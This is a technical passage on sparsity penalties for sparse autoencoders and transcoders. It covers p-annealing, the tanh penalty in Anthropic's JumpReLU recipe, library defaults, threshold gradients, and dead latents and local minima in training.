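The annealed penalty fits into any architecture that has an L1 term. In a gated SAE, that term applies to the path that decides which latents are active. Karvonen and colleagues replace it as follows:

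$$\lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i(x)) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \lambda_s\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i(x))^{p_s},$$

where $\pi_i(x)$ is the gate's value for latent $i$ before the ReLU. The rest of the loss stays the same, including an auxiliary term that asks the gate's own activations to reconstruct the input. They call the result a gated-annealed SAE and found that it needs a different coefficient from the plain gated one.

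Combining p-annealing with the gated architecture could improve the selection of latents. The L1 term shrinks the gate's activations, which can switch on the wrong latents, as in the example with four latents and three true directions. The benefit cannot come from reducing shrinkage in the output, because the gated architecture already leaves the magnitudes unpenalized.

Whether it does so in practice is less clear. The written results mostly cover the annealed standard SAE. The conclusion claims better coverage and board reconstruction than standard SAEs, but gives no figure for how much annealing adds to a gated SAE.

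### The public code

The method is available in the open-source library *dictionary_learning* by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, which has one trainer for annealed standard SAEs and another for annealed gated ones. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) include a copy of the library in the code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. In that copy, the trainers implement the published update but have different default settings:

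| Setting | Board-game experiments | Default, standard trainer | Default, gated trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at which annealing starts | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Final $p$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Form of the penalty | $\sum f^p$ | $(\sum f^p)^{1/p}$ | $\sum f^p$ |

The form of the penalty matters most. The standard trainer's default takes the $p$-th root of the sum, so making all activations 1% larger raises the penalty by 1% at every $p$, as it does with L1. If the coefficient update keeps the penalty's value constant at $P$, the total pressure to shrink the activations also stays at $P$, instead of falling to $pP$ as it would without the root.

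In the three-latent example, the root form gives slopes of 10.9, 1.73 and 0.57, five times those in the table above. The strongest latent still shrinks less than under L1, but the weaker two shrink more, which offsets the difference. The root form also penalizes inputs with many active latents very heavily. At $p = 0.2$ the root is a fifth power, so the penalty for 20 equally strong latents is 32 times that for 10, compared with twice in the published form. Using the published method requires selecting the other option.

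By default, $p$ falls in steps through ten evenly spaced values, and the code updates $\lambda$ from a queue of ten batches at each change. The first value is 1, so $p$ does not change until a ninth of the annealing period has passed. The last value is due one training step after training ends, and the schedule excludes the exact endpoint, according to a comment in the code. With a final $p$ of 0.2, training would finish at 0.29, where the pull on the scale is about 44% stronger than at 0.2 for the same $P$. A "continuous" setting updates $p$ at every training step and comes closer to the published equation. Setting annealing to stop before the end of training also solves the problem, and it gives the SAE some time at the final $p$.

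A final $p$ of exactly zero is unusable because L0 provides no gradient. With the root form, the code also computes $1/p$ at $p = 0$ while preparing the last update, so a run with the standard trainer's defaults should fail with a division error during the final stage.

Neither trainer adds a small constant inside the power or clips its gradients, although the library's JumpReLU trainer and one of its TopK trainers do clip theirs. The infinite slope at exactly zero does not cause a NaN, because the ReLU in PyTorch (the framework behind the library) returns a zero gradient for an inactive unit instead of multiplying the infinite slope by zero. Tiny positive activations can still produce very large gradients. At $p = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty's slope at an activation of $10^{-8}$ is about 500,000, a hundred times that of the square root.

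The optimiser, Adam, softens the effect because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a single huge gradient doesn't cause an equally huge step. But the huge gradient stays in that estimate for around a thousand steps, during which the affected weights learn more slowly. Adding $\epsilon$ to the activation, as with the square root, would limit the slope, but at $p = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ the largest slope is still about 12,600.

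The library can also rescale a language model's activations to a mean squared norm of 1 before training, which Marks and colleagues recommend for reusing settings across layers or models. This suits p-annealing because the coefficient update adapts to the activation scale once $p$ begins to fall, and rescaling adjusts for scale when the initial coefficient is used. Rescaling also puts most activations below 1, where a constant $\lambda$ works worst.

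### How much depends on the schedule

Karvonen and colleagues report results for one starting step and one final power, but the algebra gives some idea of what to expect from other final powers. If an L1 SAE has a $\gamma$ of 0.80, annealing at a constant penalty value would raise it to about 0.89 with a final power of 0.5, 0.95 with 0.2 and 0.98 with 0.1. Each further reduction gains less, while the slope near zero gets steeper, so the best final power is probably above zero. Its value depends on the training difficulties, which this formula ignores.

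Starting annealing at step 10,000 also suits only runs of a similar length. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained the SAEs in *Aligned Training* on 50 million tokens. In batches of 8,192, that would be about 6,100 steps, so annealing on the 2024 schedule would never begin. A starting point set as a fraction of the run, such as the 27% in the board-game experiments, is easier to apply to runs of other lengths.

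Brzozowski and Chung tested whether p-annealing combines well with their own method, which forces the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column to equal one. They used layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and three random seeds. The combination explained more of the variance at most sparsity levels and had far fewer dead latents, though p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the loss among the sparsest SAEs. They did not vary the final power or the start or shape of the decline, so the experiment provides little evidence about the schedule.

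The comparison shows that annealing leaves room for improvement in how the encoder and decoder fit together. It can't show how much of the improvement comes from less shrinkage, because the formula for $\gamma$ depends on the SAE being able to rescale its encoder while the decoder stays fixed, and the constraint prevents this.

A direct test of the schedule would train SAEs to the same final power with and without the L1 phase and compare them at equal L0. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for another SAE library, describes a setting that could be used for the runs without the L1 phase. It fixes the power throughout training, for example at 0.7. The trap near zero is still narrow at that power, so the two methods might differ very little. The L1 phase should matter more at 0.2, where a fixed-power SAE would encounter the full barrier before it had learned any directions.

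## The tanh penalty

Unlike the square root, the logarithm and annealed powers, the tanh penalty has an upper bound. Researchers at Anthropic tried it in early 2024 and set it aside, but added it to their standard training recipe within a year. Other groups then copied the recipe, mostly for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input.

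### The February 2024 trial

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, the team suspected that shrinkage was one reason why its SAEs recovered less of the loss than hoped. To remove it, they replaced the L1 penalty with a form they took from Hurley and Rickard (2008):

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf).$$

The penalty has slope $A$ at zero and levels off at $A/B$. A barely active latent therefore gets the same push towards zero as under an L1 penalty with coefficient $A$, while a strongly active latent gets almost none.

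The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to dense latents. Many more latents were active on a large share of inputs than under L1, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of inputs. The team varied $A$ and $B$ widely and tried several small architectural changes, but none of these fixed the problem.

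The one-latent calculation shows what such a sweep covers. With half the squared error in the loss, measuring activations in units of $A$ (so that $f = Au$ and the ideal activation is $A\zeta$) gives

$$J = A^2\Big[\tfrac12(u-\zeta)^2 + \frac{1}{AB}\tanh(AB\,u)\Big].$$

Apart from its overall scale, the penalty depends only on the product $AB$. Lowering $AB$ moves the penalty from an L0 count towards L1, so a low enough $B$ must bring back the behaviour of L1, including its lower firing frequencies. Therefore, either the sweep stopped before that point, or the dense latents disappeared only when the improvement in the frontier did too.

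The team had no firm explanation for the dense latents and concluded that tanh no longer looked promising. They still considered a modified penalty a plausible solution to shrinkage, but were more hopeful about Wright and Sharkey's approach, which fine-tunes part of the SAE without a penalty.

### The January 2025 recipe

Anthropic reassessed its view of dense latents in June 2024. Seven months later, tanh was back in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), in a description of how the team trained SAEs and crosscoders (SAEs that read from several layers or several models at once). The encoder now used JumpReLU, with each latent's threshold written as $e^{t_i}$, so that training adjusts its logarithm $t_i$. The loss has three terms:

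$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \tanh\big(c f_i \lVert d_i\rVert_2\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{t_i} - f_i\big)\lVert d_i\rVert_2.$$

For an SAE, the target $y$ is the input itself. The middle term is the sparsity penalty, with $c = 4$. The last term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, is a small penalty on latents that do not fire, with $\lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}$.

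Anthropic gives values of $\lambda$ "around 10" in one place and calls 20 a reasonable default in another. The team had not extensively ablated its choices and offered the recipe as a starting point for other groups. The recipe comes without measurements of each part's contribution, so the reasons for most parts have to come from the mathematics.

As with L1, including the decoder length $\lVert d_i\rVert_2$ in the penalty prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. With this factor, the tanh acts on $f_i\lVert d_i\rVert_2$, the length of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. $c$ therefore sets the contribution length at which the penalty levels off, regardless of how the SAE divides that length between activation and decoder.

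After training, Anthropic rescales the SAE so that every decoder column has length one. The published conversion multiplies the encoder weights and biases by the old column length but omits a step for the thresholds. The thresholds must be multiplied by the same factor to keep the predictions the same, which means adding $\log\lVert d_i\rVert_2$ to $t_i$.

### Lambda as a price

With $c = 4$, the penalty reaches its ceiling quickly:

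| Weighted activation $f\lVert d\rVert$ | Penalty as a share of $\lambda$ | Slope as a share of its value at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 7% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Beyond a weighted activation of about 0.5, the penalty is almost exactly $\lambda$ per active latent. Turning on an isolated latent that could contribute a length $z$ reduces the squared error by $z^2$, so it lowers the total loss if $z^2 > \lambda$. The threshold for $z$ is 3.2 when $\lambda = 10$ and 4.5 when $\lambda = 20$. At these lengths the slope of tanh is more than ten billion times smaller than at zero, so the penalty shrinks latents above the threshold by practically nothing. An L1 penalty with the same threshold of 4.5 would subtract 4.5 from every active latent.

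The meaning of these numbers depends on how the data is scaled. Anthropic multiplies the dataset by one constant so that the average length of an input vector is $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is its dimension. Each coordinate then has a mean square of about 1, so activating a latent at $\lambda = 20$ adds as much to the loss as reconstructing 20 average coordinates as zero.

Such a convention matters more for tanh than for a pure power. Rescaling the activations changes only the right $\lambda$ for an Lp penalty, but tanh also has a length scale, $1/c$. If the activation vectors become $s$ times larger, $\lambda$ must be multiplied by $s^2$ and $c$ divided by $s$ to get the same SAE. For example, the *dictionary_learning* library can rescale activations to a mean squared norm of 1. For $n = 4{,}096$, this makes them 64 times smaller than in Anthropic's convention, so the equivalent settings are $c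 = 256$ and $\lambda \approx 0.005$. With $c$ left at 4, most contributions would fall on the nearly straight part of the curve, and the penalty would act much like L1.

Anthropic says it wants the same $\lambda$ to mean the same thing for language models of different sizes. It does if the penalty per active latent is measured relative to one input coordinate, but not if it is measured relative to the whole input, whose squared length is about $n$. An SAE that does better than outputting zero must have a total loss below $n$, and the penalty is roughly $\lambda$ times L0, so L0 must be below about $n/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 20$, the limit is about 205 active latents for $n = 4{,}096$ but only 26 for $n = 512$. The same $\lambda$ can therefore produce very different values of L0 in models of different widths.

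### Thresholds and the straight-through gradient

Storing the logarithm of the threshold keeps the threshold positive, and makes a training step of a given size change it by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. The threshold has no useful gradient on a single input, but the average loss over many inputs does change with it, since a few latents always lie close to their thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who count active latents instead of using tanh, derive the exact gradient of this average with respect to a threshold $\theta_i = e^{t_i}$:

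$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat x)\,\big|\,\pi_i=\theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the encoder's value for latent $i$ before thresholding, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of these values at the threshold. The bracketed expression compares the reduction in reconstruction error from a latent at the threshold with its penalty $\lambda$. If the reduction is less than $\lambda$, gradient descent raises the threshold. The straight-through estimator approximates this gradient from a batch, using only encoder values within a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold.

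Anthropic uses a far wider window, $\varepsilon = 2$, than Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who found that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ worked well on normalised data. Part of the difference may come from the units. If the earlier normalisation gives the whole vector a mean squared length of 1, their window corresponds to about 0.06 in Anthropic's units for a model with 3,584 dimensions, which is still more than 30 times narrower than Anthropic's. A wide window reduces noise by averaging over more inputs, but it also counts latents far from the threshold, which biases the estimate.

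In the L0 version, the penalty trains only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder learn only to reconstruct, as in a TopK SAE. Anthropic instead applies the straight-through estimator's gradient to all parameters, so the encoder also learns to keep latents off.

The published formulas do not fully match this description. They use a substitute derivative only for the threshold. The derivative with respect to the encoder's value is the ordinary one, 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Raising an encoder value slightly has the same effect on whether the latent is active as lowering its threshold, so a full version would give the encoder value a matching term of opposite sign. The derivative for $t$ also appears to lack a factor of $e^t$. Anthropic gives $-e^t/\varepsilon$, which is the estimator's derivative with respect to the threshold $e^t$, and the chain rule would multiply it by another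 $e^t$. The missing factor probably has little effect, because the recipe uses the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels constant factors in a parameter's gradient.

Even with ordinary derivatives, tanh gives a gradient to parameters that an L0 count does not. The tanh penalty depends on the size of an active latent's contribution, so the encoder weights and the decoder norm receive a gradient whenever that contribution is on the steep part of the curve. How often this happens depends on the threshold.

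### Where the threshold starts

Anthropic writes that $t$ starts at 0.1. Since $t$ is a logarithm, the threshold would start at $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$. If the decoder columns had length one, the penalty on a latent just above this threshold would already be 99.97% of its ceiling. The columns actually start shorter, with random entries between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ and an average length of about 0.58. The weighted activation at the threshold is then 0.64, where the penalty is still 98.8% of its ceiling and has 2.4% of its slope at zero.

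On this reading, the slope of tanh puts almost no pressure on active latents, so nearly all of the gradient towards sparsity has to come from the straight-through estimator, through inactive latents. An inactive latent has $f = 0$, where the tanh penalty has its maximum slope, $\lambda c\lVert d\rVert$. If the latent's encoder value lies in the window below the threshold, the estimator multiplies this slope by $-e^t/\varepsilon$, and the resulting gradient raises the threshold.

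For columns of length one, each input in the window below the threshold pushes the threshold up with strength $4.4\lambda/\varepsilon$, while inputs in the window above it contribute almost nothing. Under a direct L0 penalty, each input on either side contributes $\lambda/\varepsilon$. If encoder values are equally common above and below the threshold, the tanh penalty therefore acts much like an L0 penalty with a rougher gradient, and pushes the threshold up about 2.2 times as hard for the same $\lambda$.

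The other possibility is that the threshold itself started at 0.1, which means $t = \log 0.1 \approx -2.3$. A latent just above the threshold would then have a weighted activation between 0.06 and 0.1, where tanh keeps 86% to 95% of its maximum slope. In this case the penalty does push weak active latents down until they drop below the threshold and switch off. It has little effect on latents with weighted activations above about 0.5.

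The rest of the initialisation favours the smaller threshold. Anthropic initialises the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input. For an SAE, it initialises the encoder to $n/m$ times the transpose of the decoder, where $m$ is the number of latents. With this factor, the encoder and decoder together would return about a third of the input if every latent were active, for any $m$.

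Suppose $n = 4{,}096$ and $m = 65{,}536$, with random decoder directions and inputs that have no common offset. If the threshold is 1.1, the 10,000 active latents all start with activations slightly above 1.1 and together produce a reconstruction more than twice as long as the input, with about three times the squared error of outputting zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the starting error is a little over half that of outputting zero.

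A later paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), used almost the same recipe and also started low, with an initial value of $\log 0.1$. Piotrowski works at Anthropic, so this may well be the intended setting, but they could have chosen the value themselves.

The starting point matters most in short runs, because Adam changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on 400 million tokens in batches of 32,768, or about 12,200 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0002. The log threshold could rise by about 2.4, taking the threshold from 0.1 to about 1.1. The break-even length for their final $\lambda$ of 10 is 3.2, so the thresholds cannot reach it unless the decoder columns grow. The encoder must help keep weak latents off. In a run ten times as long, the thresholds would have time to reach the break-even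 length from either starting point.

### Raising the price during training

Anthropic raises $\lambda$ linearly from zero to its final value over the whole run. As in p-annealing, this is probably meant to let latents grow before the penalty can trap them at zero, but here only $\lambda$ changes and the shape of the penalty stays fixed.

At full strength, the penalty can keep a latent at zero even when activating it would lower the total loss. With $\lambda = 20$ and $c = 4$, the penalty's slope at zero is 80 for a decoder column of length one. The squared error pushes an inactive latent with ideal contribution $z$ upwards with a slope of $2z$, so zero stays a local minimum for every $z$ below 40, although activating the latent lowers the total loss from $z = 4.5$. But only a narrow range of activations leads back to zero. When $z = 10$, the latent returns to zero only from activations below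 0.33, and moves towards 10 from anywhere above that.

With a final $\lambda$ of 20, the one-latent problem has a single minimum only for about the first 0.8% of the run, while $\lambda$ is below 0.16. After that, the break-even length grows with the square root of training progress, reaching 1 after 5% of the run, 2.2 after a quarter and 4.5 at the end. It therefore rises fastest early in the run, even though $\lambda$ increases at a constant rate.

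As in p-annealing, the SAE has no time to settle under its final penalty. Anthropic lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. In that period $\lambda$ rises from 16 to 20 and the break-even length from 4.0 to 4.5, while the SAE adapts more and more slowly. Some latents that reduced the total loss at $\lambda = 16$ may therefore remain active at the end, even though they increase it at $\lambda = 20$.

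The tanh penalty's slope is at most 80 for a column of length one. This bound also makes its gradients easier to handle than those of a power penalty with an exponent below one, which have no upper limit. Anthropic also clips the norm of the whole gradient to 1.

### The cost of not firing

A ramp does not help a latent that never activates, because the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient. The pre-act loss is meant to revive such latents, and Anthropic found it extremely helpful in reducing dead latents.

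As Anthropic prints it, the term depends on $e^t - f$, the gap between the threshold and the activation. An inactive latent has $f = 0$ however far its encoder value lies below the threshold. Outside the straight-through window, the printed term could therefore lower the threshold or shorten the decoder column, but it could not train the encoder. The name "pre-act" suggests that the intended quantity is the value before thresholding, and Shabalin and Piotrowski write it that way:

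$$\lambda_P\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i-\pi_i)\lVert d_i\rVert_2.$$

In this form, every input on which a latent is off pushes that latent's pre-activation up at a constant rate, no matter how far it is below the activation threshold.

The coefficient can be tiny because most latents are off on most inputs. For a latent that is active on a share $q$ of inputs, with a decoder column of length one, the upward push per active input is about $\lambda_P/q$. With $\lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}$, the push is 0.003 for a latent active on one input in 1,000, which is too small to matter, but 3 for a latent active on one in a million. The term therefore acts mainly on dead or nearly dead latents. Anthropic recommends scaling the coefficient down relative to those of the other terms by roughly the typical activation frequency.

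The starting biases serve the same purpose. They make 10,000 of the 65,536 latents active per input, so each latent is active on about 15% of inputs at first. Every latent therefore receives many reconstruction gradients before the rising sparsity penalty turns most of them off. Anthropic considers this initialisation important for avoiding dead latents.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

The best-known use of tanh is in Anthropic's work on tracing computations through a language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders to predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. A latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The sparsity term is

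$$\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of latent $i$ in layer $\ell$ and $W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is the concatenation of all its decoder vectors.

The ceiling has a larger effect here than in an SAE, because writing to additional layers barely increases the penalty. Suppose a latent contributes a vector of length 1 to a single layer. With $c = 4$, the penalty is $0.9993\lambda$. If the latent contributes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the concatenated vector has length 4, and the penalty rises by less than 0.1%. An L1 penalty on the same length would quadruple. Tanh, like an L0 count, therefore favours one latent that writes to many layers, which is the purpose of the architecture, over separate latents that represent the same concept in each layer.

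Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because this gave interpretable results. In the 18-layer model they could keep $\lambda$ constant across transcoder sizes, but in Haiku they had to raise it for larger transcoders to stop L0 from growing. So $\lambda$ doesn't determine the number of active latents, even when it acts as a penalty per latent.

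In 2025, JumpReLU with tanh modestly outperformed the alternatives in the trade-off between squared error and L0, but the researchers suspected that other combinations could do about as well. This claim is more cautious than the "wide margin" reported in 2024. The earlier comparison was with L1 in an SAE, while the 2025 choice was between several methods that may already have avoided most shrinkage.

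The support from crosscoders is weaker. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, call tanh and TopK "more performant" sparsity penalties but use L1 to keep the explanation simple. They train a single crosscoder on two language models to find out which latents the models share. Its L1 term is

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_m\lVert W^m_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert,$$

where $m$ runs over the two models.

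Replacing this L1 term with tanh could change both the frontier and how strongly the crosscoder favors latents exclusive to one model. Under L1, a latent that writes equally strongly to both models incurs twice the penalty of one that writes to a single model, which encourages exclusive latents. If tanh is applied to the summed length, the penalty levels off at the same maximum for both kinds of latent, so sharing adds almost nothing to it. Applying tanh to each model separately and adding the results would restore the double penalty for sharing. A description of a tanh crosscoder for comparing models therefore has to specify which form it uses.

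By 2026 researchers outside Anthropic were using the penalty too. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released an open-source library for cross-layer transcoders whose loss adds two terms to the squared error:

$$\lambda_0\sum_\ell\tanh\big(C\,z_\ell\odot\lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}\rVert\big)+\lambda_1\sum_\ell\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{\tau}-h^{\mathrm{pre}}_\ell\big)\lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}\rVert.$$

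Here $z_\ell$ contains the activations in layer $\ell$, $h^{\mathrm{pre}}_\ell$ contains the encoder values before thresholding, and $\tau$ is the log threshold. The operator $\odot$ multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector. The best settings were $\lambda_0 = 2$ for GPT-2, with a final L0 of 10.0, and $\lambda_0 = 12$ for Llama-3.2-1B, with a final L0 of 22.5. Both transcoders explained about 75% of the variance.

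In the GPT-2 training curves, L0 fell by a factor of about 1,000 as the ramp raised $\lambda_0$, while the number of dead latents grew. Explained variance peaked early and then declined. On Llama, L0 was already below 100 a third of the way through training. For much of the run, reconstruction thus gets worse as sparsity improves, as expected when the sparsity penalty increases.

Draye and colleagues' values of $\lambda_0$ are hard to transfer because they describe the activations as having approximately unit norm, which is ambiguous. The phrase probably refers to Anthropic's convention, in which each coordinate has a mean square of about 1. If instead the MLP outputs of Llama's 16 layers each had length 1, their total squared length would be 16, and at the full penalty of 12 per latent, fewer than two latents could reduce the error by enough to offset their penalties. An L0 of 22.5 would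 then be possible only if most active latents stayed on the steep part of the curve, where the penalty is a small fraction of its full value.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders for single layers of language models. They wanted to know how many transcoder latents correspond to individual neurons of the MLP, and their tanh term is identical to Anthropic's. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used the term from *Circuit Tracing* in cross-layer transcoders for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Both groups kept $c = 4$ and the linear ramp but changed other constants:

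| Setting | Anthropic, 2025 | Shabalin and Piotrowski | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final $\lambda$ | around 10, or 20 | 10 | best of 1 to 5 |
| Coefficient of the pre-act loss | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| Initial threshold | 1.1 as written, probably 0.1 | 0.1, stored as $\log 0.1$ | 0.03 |

Chen and colleagues also give a different pre-act loss, the sum of $-\pi_i$ over all latents, with no ReLU and no decoder length. This version no longer penalizes only inactivity, because it pushes up the encoder values of active latents as well as inactive ones, however large those values become. The coefficient is small enough that this may do little harm.

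In their sweep on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, raising either L0 or the number of latents increased explained variance but lowered monosemanticity, a measure of the similarity between images that activate the same latent. They settled on an L0 of 35 and 6,144 latents as a compromise, so the best $\lambda$ for this purpose was not the one with the best reconstruction.

The three 2026 papers show that the recipe works outside Anthropic, on open language models and on images, but none of them set out to compare tanh with other penalties. The constant $c = 4$ seems to have been copied from paper to paper rather than repeatedly tested.

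### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

Tanh has not become the general standard for JumpReLU SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses the L0 penalty and straight-through estimator of Rajamanoharan and colleagues. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows Gemma Scope for SAEs on the Qwen3 models and cites its strong performance in practice as a reason.

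Other work combines parts of both recipes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a JumpReLU cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B as a baseline for their own method. They took the pre-act loss from Anthropic, with the same coefficient of $3\times10^{-6}$, and raised $\lambda$ linearly from 0 to 5 over the first quarter of training. In place of tanh they used a quadratic penalty on the distance from a target L0, which comes from the successor to Gemma Scope:

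$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\mathrm{target}}}\big(\lVert a\rVert_0-L_0^{\mathrm{target}}\big)^2.$$

With this penalty, the amount added by one more latent depends on how many others are active. The derivative with respect to L0 is $4\lambda(L_0 - L_0^{\mathrm{target}})/L_0^{\mathrm{target}}$, which is zero at the target. Near the target, an additional latent adds almost nothing to the penalty, so any latent that reduces the error is worth keeping. Zhuo and colleagues set a target of 360 and ended with 452 active latents per token. Ignoring the variation between tokens, the derivative at that point is $4 \times 5 \times 92/360 \approx 5.1$ per latent, close to the values of $\lambda$ in the tanh runs. A fixed penalty of 5.1 per latent would have discouraged one more latent equally at that L0, but it would not have weakened as L0 fell further.

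## Training failures: local minima, dead latents and dense latents

A penalty that reduces shrinkage can still produce a poor SAE. Training can settle in a poor solution, some latents can die, others can become active on a large share of inputs, and the result can change with the random seed. These problems also occur without nonconvex penalties, so it is hard to tell how much the shape of a penalty contributes to them.

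### Local minima

The proof by Lu and colleagues that an SAE loss can have $2^d$ local minima concerns a single input and a decoder with $d$ fixed orthogonal directions. Training can change only the length $w_i$ of each direction and the encoder. The encoder may be any function, so it can choose each activation $f_i$ freely. The loss then splits into a separate problem for each latent:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[(a_i - w_i f_i)^2 + \lambda_1 h(f_i) + \lambda_2 w_i^2\Big].$$

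Here $a_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the input and $h$ is the sparsity penalty. Each term can have one local minimum with the latent off and another with it on, so the $d$ terms together can have $2^d$ local minima.

The theorem also covers L1, because the learned lengths make that problem nonconvex too. The total penalty grows as the two-thirds power of a latent's contribution, as in the L1 baseline of Lu and colleagues' experiments, so the penalty's slope at zero is infinite. With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, a latent has two minima whenever $a_i$ exceeds about 1.24. An input with 512 such coordinates would have $2^{512}$ minima, or about $10^{154}$.

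The extra minima in the theorem are therefore not specific to nonconvex penalties. But most SAEs fix the column lengths or include them in the penalty instead of penalizing their squares. Under either convention, L1 has only one optimal reconstruction in this setting, while the square-root penalty still has two local minima for every sufficiently strong latent.

If the sparsity penalty is bounded, as tanh is, an SAE trained with a penalty on squared decoder weights can let an activation grow without limit while its decoder column shrinks towards zero. The reconstruction stays perfect, the sparsity penalty stays at its maximum and the penalty on the squared length vanishes. Lu and colleagues count this limit as a local minimum at infinity. Penalizing squared decoder weights therefore does not fully prevent rescaling with tanh, which also requires fixed decoder column lengths or a length-weighted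 penalty.

The count of $2^d$ applies to a single input whose activations can be chosen freely. A real encoder shares its weights across billions of inputs, so a latent stuck at zero on one input may become active there after other inputs have changed the weights. The count is therefore little help in estimating how many poor solutions a training run could converge to.

Lu and colleagues' modified variational autoencoder has a single minimum in the same setting. It adds random noise to the latents and averages the loss over that noise, which smooths out the extra minima. On activations of a Pythia model, it reached an error of 39.5 with 22.5 active dimensions, both well below the log penalty's figures. The two autoencoders also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from avoiding local minima.

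Evidence of local minima from trained SAEs is mostly indirect. Karvonen and colleagues reported that training with a low fixed power got stuck in early experiments, and Riggs and Brinkmann got worse results with a fourth-root penalty than with a square-root penalty. Neither group showed that training with the same loss from different starting points ends at different loss values.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to such a test, although they use TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on GPT-2 from ten initializations, using the same batches in the same order. In one set of runs, they started a single latent along the direction in which the model's activations vary most, and left it free to change. This lowered the median number of live latents from 2,864 to 2,106 and raised the share of variance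 left unexplained outside that direction from 14.9% to 16.5%. One latent's starting direction can therefore change the outcome considerably even without a penalty, at least within 20,000 training steps.

The known remedies, such as annealing the power or raising the coefficient slowly, all postpone the steep part of the penalty.

### How latents die

A latent that is off on every input gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it usually stays dead. It can recover only if a change elsewhere, such as in the shared decoder bias, happens to turn it on.

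New latents are especially vulnerable to dying because their directions start out random and match the data poorly, so they activate weakly. The gradient that improves a decoder direction is proportional to the latent's activation, so weak latents learn slowly, and a nonconvex penalty is steepest when activations are small.

Suppose a latent could usefully contribute 1.5 but currently has an activation of 0.01. The reconstruction error pushes the activation up with a strength of 1.49. Of the matched penalties from the one-latent example, L1 pushes down with a strength of 1, so the latent grows. The logarithm and tanh push down with a strength of about 2.0 and the square root with 2.7, so the latent switches off under all three. If this happens on every input, the latent dies before it has learned a useful direction.

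L1 also causes dead latents. Anthropic's February 2024 notes examine the rarely active latents that took up most of the capacity of its very wide L1 SAEs. A replication by Neel Nanda had shown that these latents had nearly identical encoder vectors but decoder vectors that looked random.

In Anthropic's explanation, these latents never found a useful decoder direction. Whenever one activated, the gradient pushed its activation down and shrank its weights on most of the model's neurons. The remaining weights were on neurons with weak activity across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracted a constant bias from its input, so these neurons supplied an almost constant value. Weights with the opposite sign to that value acted as an extra negative bias that kept the latents off. Anthropic confirmed some implications of this explanation on larger models.

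### Feature starvation under L1

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents under an L1 penalty to overlapping decoder directions. For a fixed decoder, the ideal activations solve a lasso problem. When several directions are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can greatly change these activations or switch the solution from one latent to another. An encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU cannot reproduce these abrupt changes, so training leaves some latents permanently off.

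They measure the instability with a constant that scales as

$$\frac{\lVert D_{\mathrm{off}}^{\top} D_{\mathrm{on}} \rVert_2}{\lambda_{\min}(D_{\mathrm{on}}^{\top} D_{\mathrm{on}})},$$

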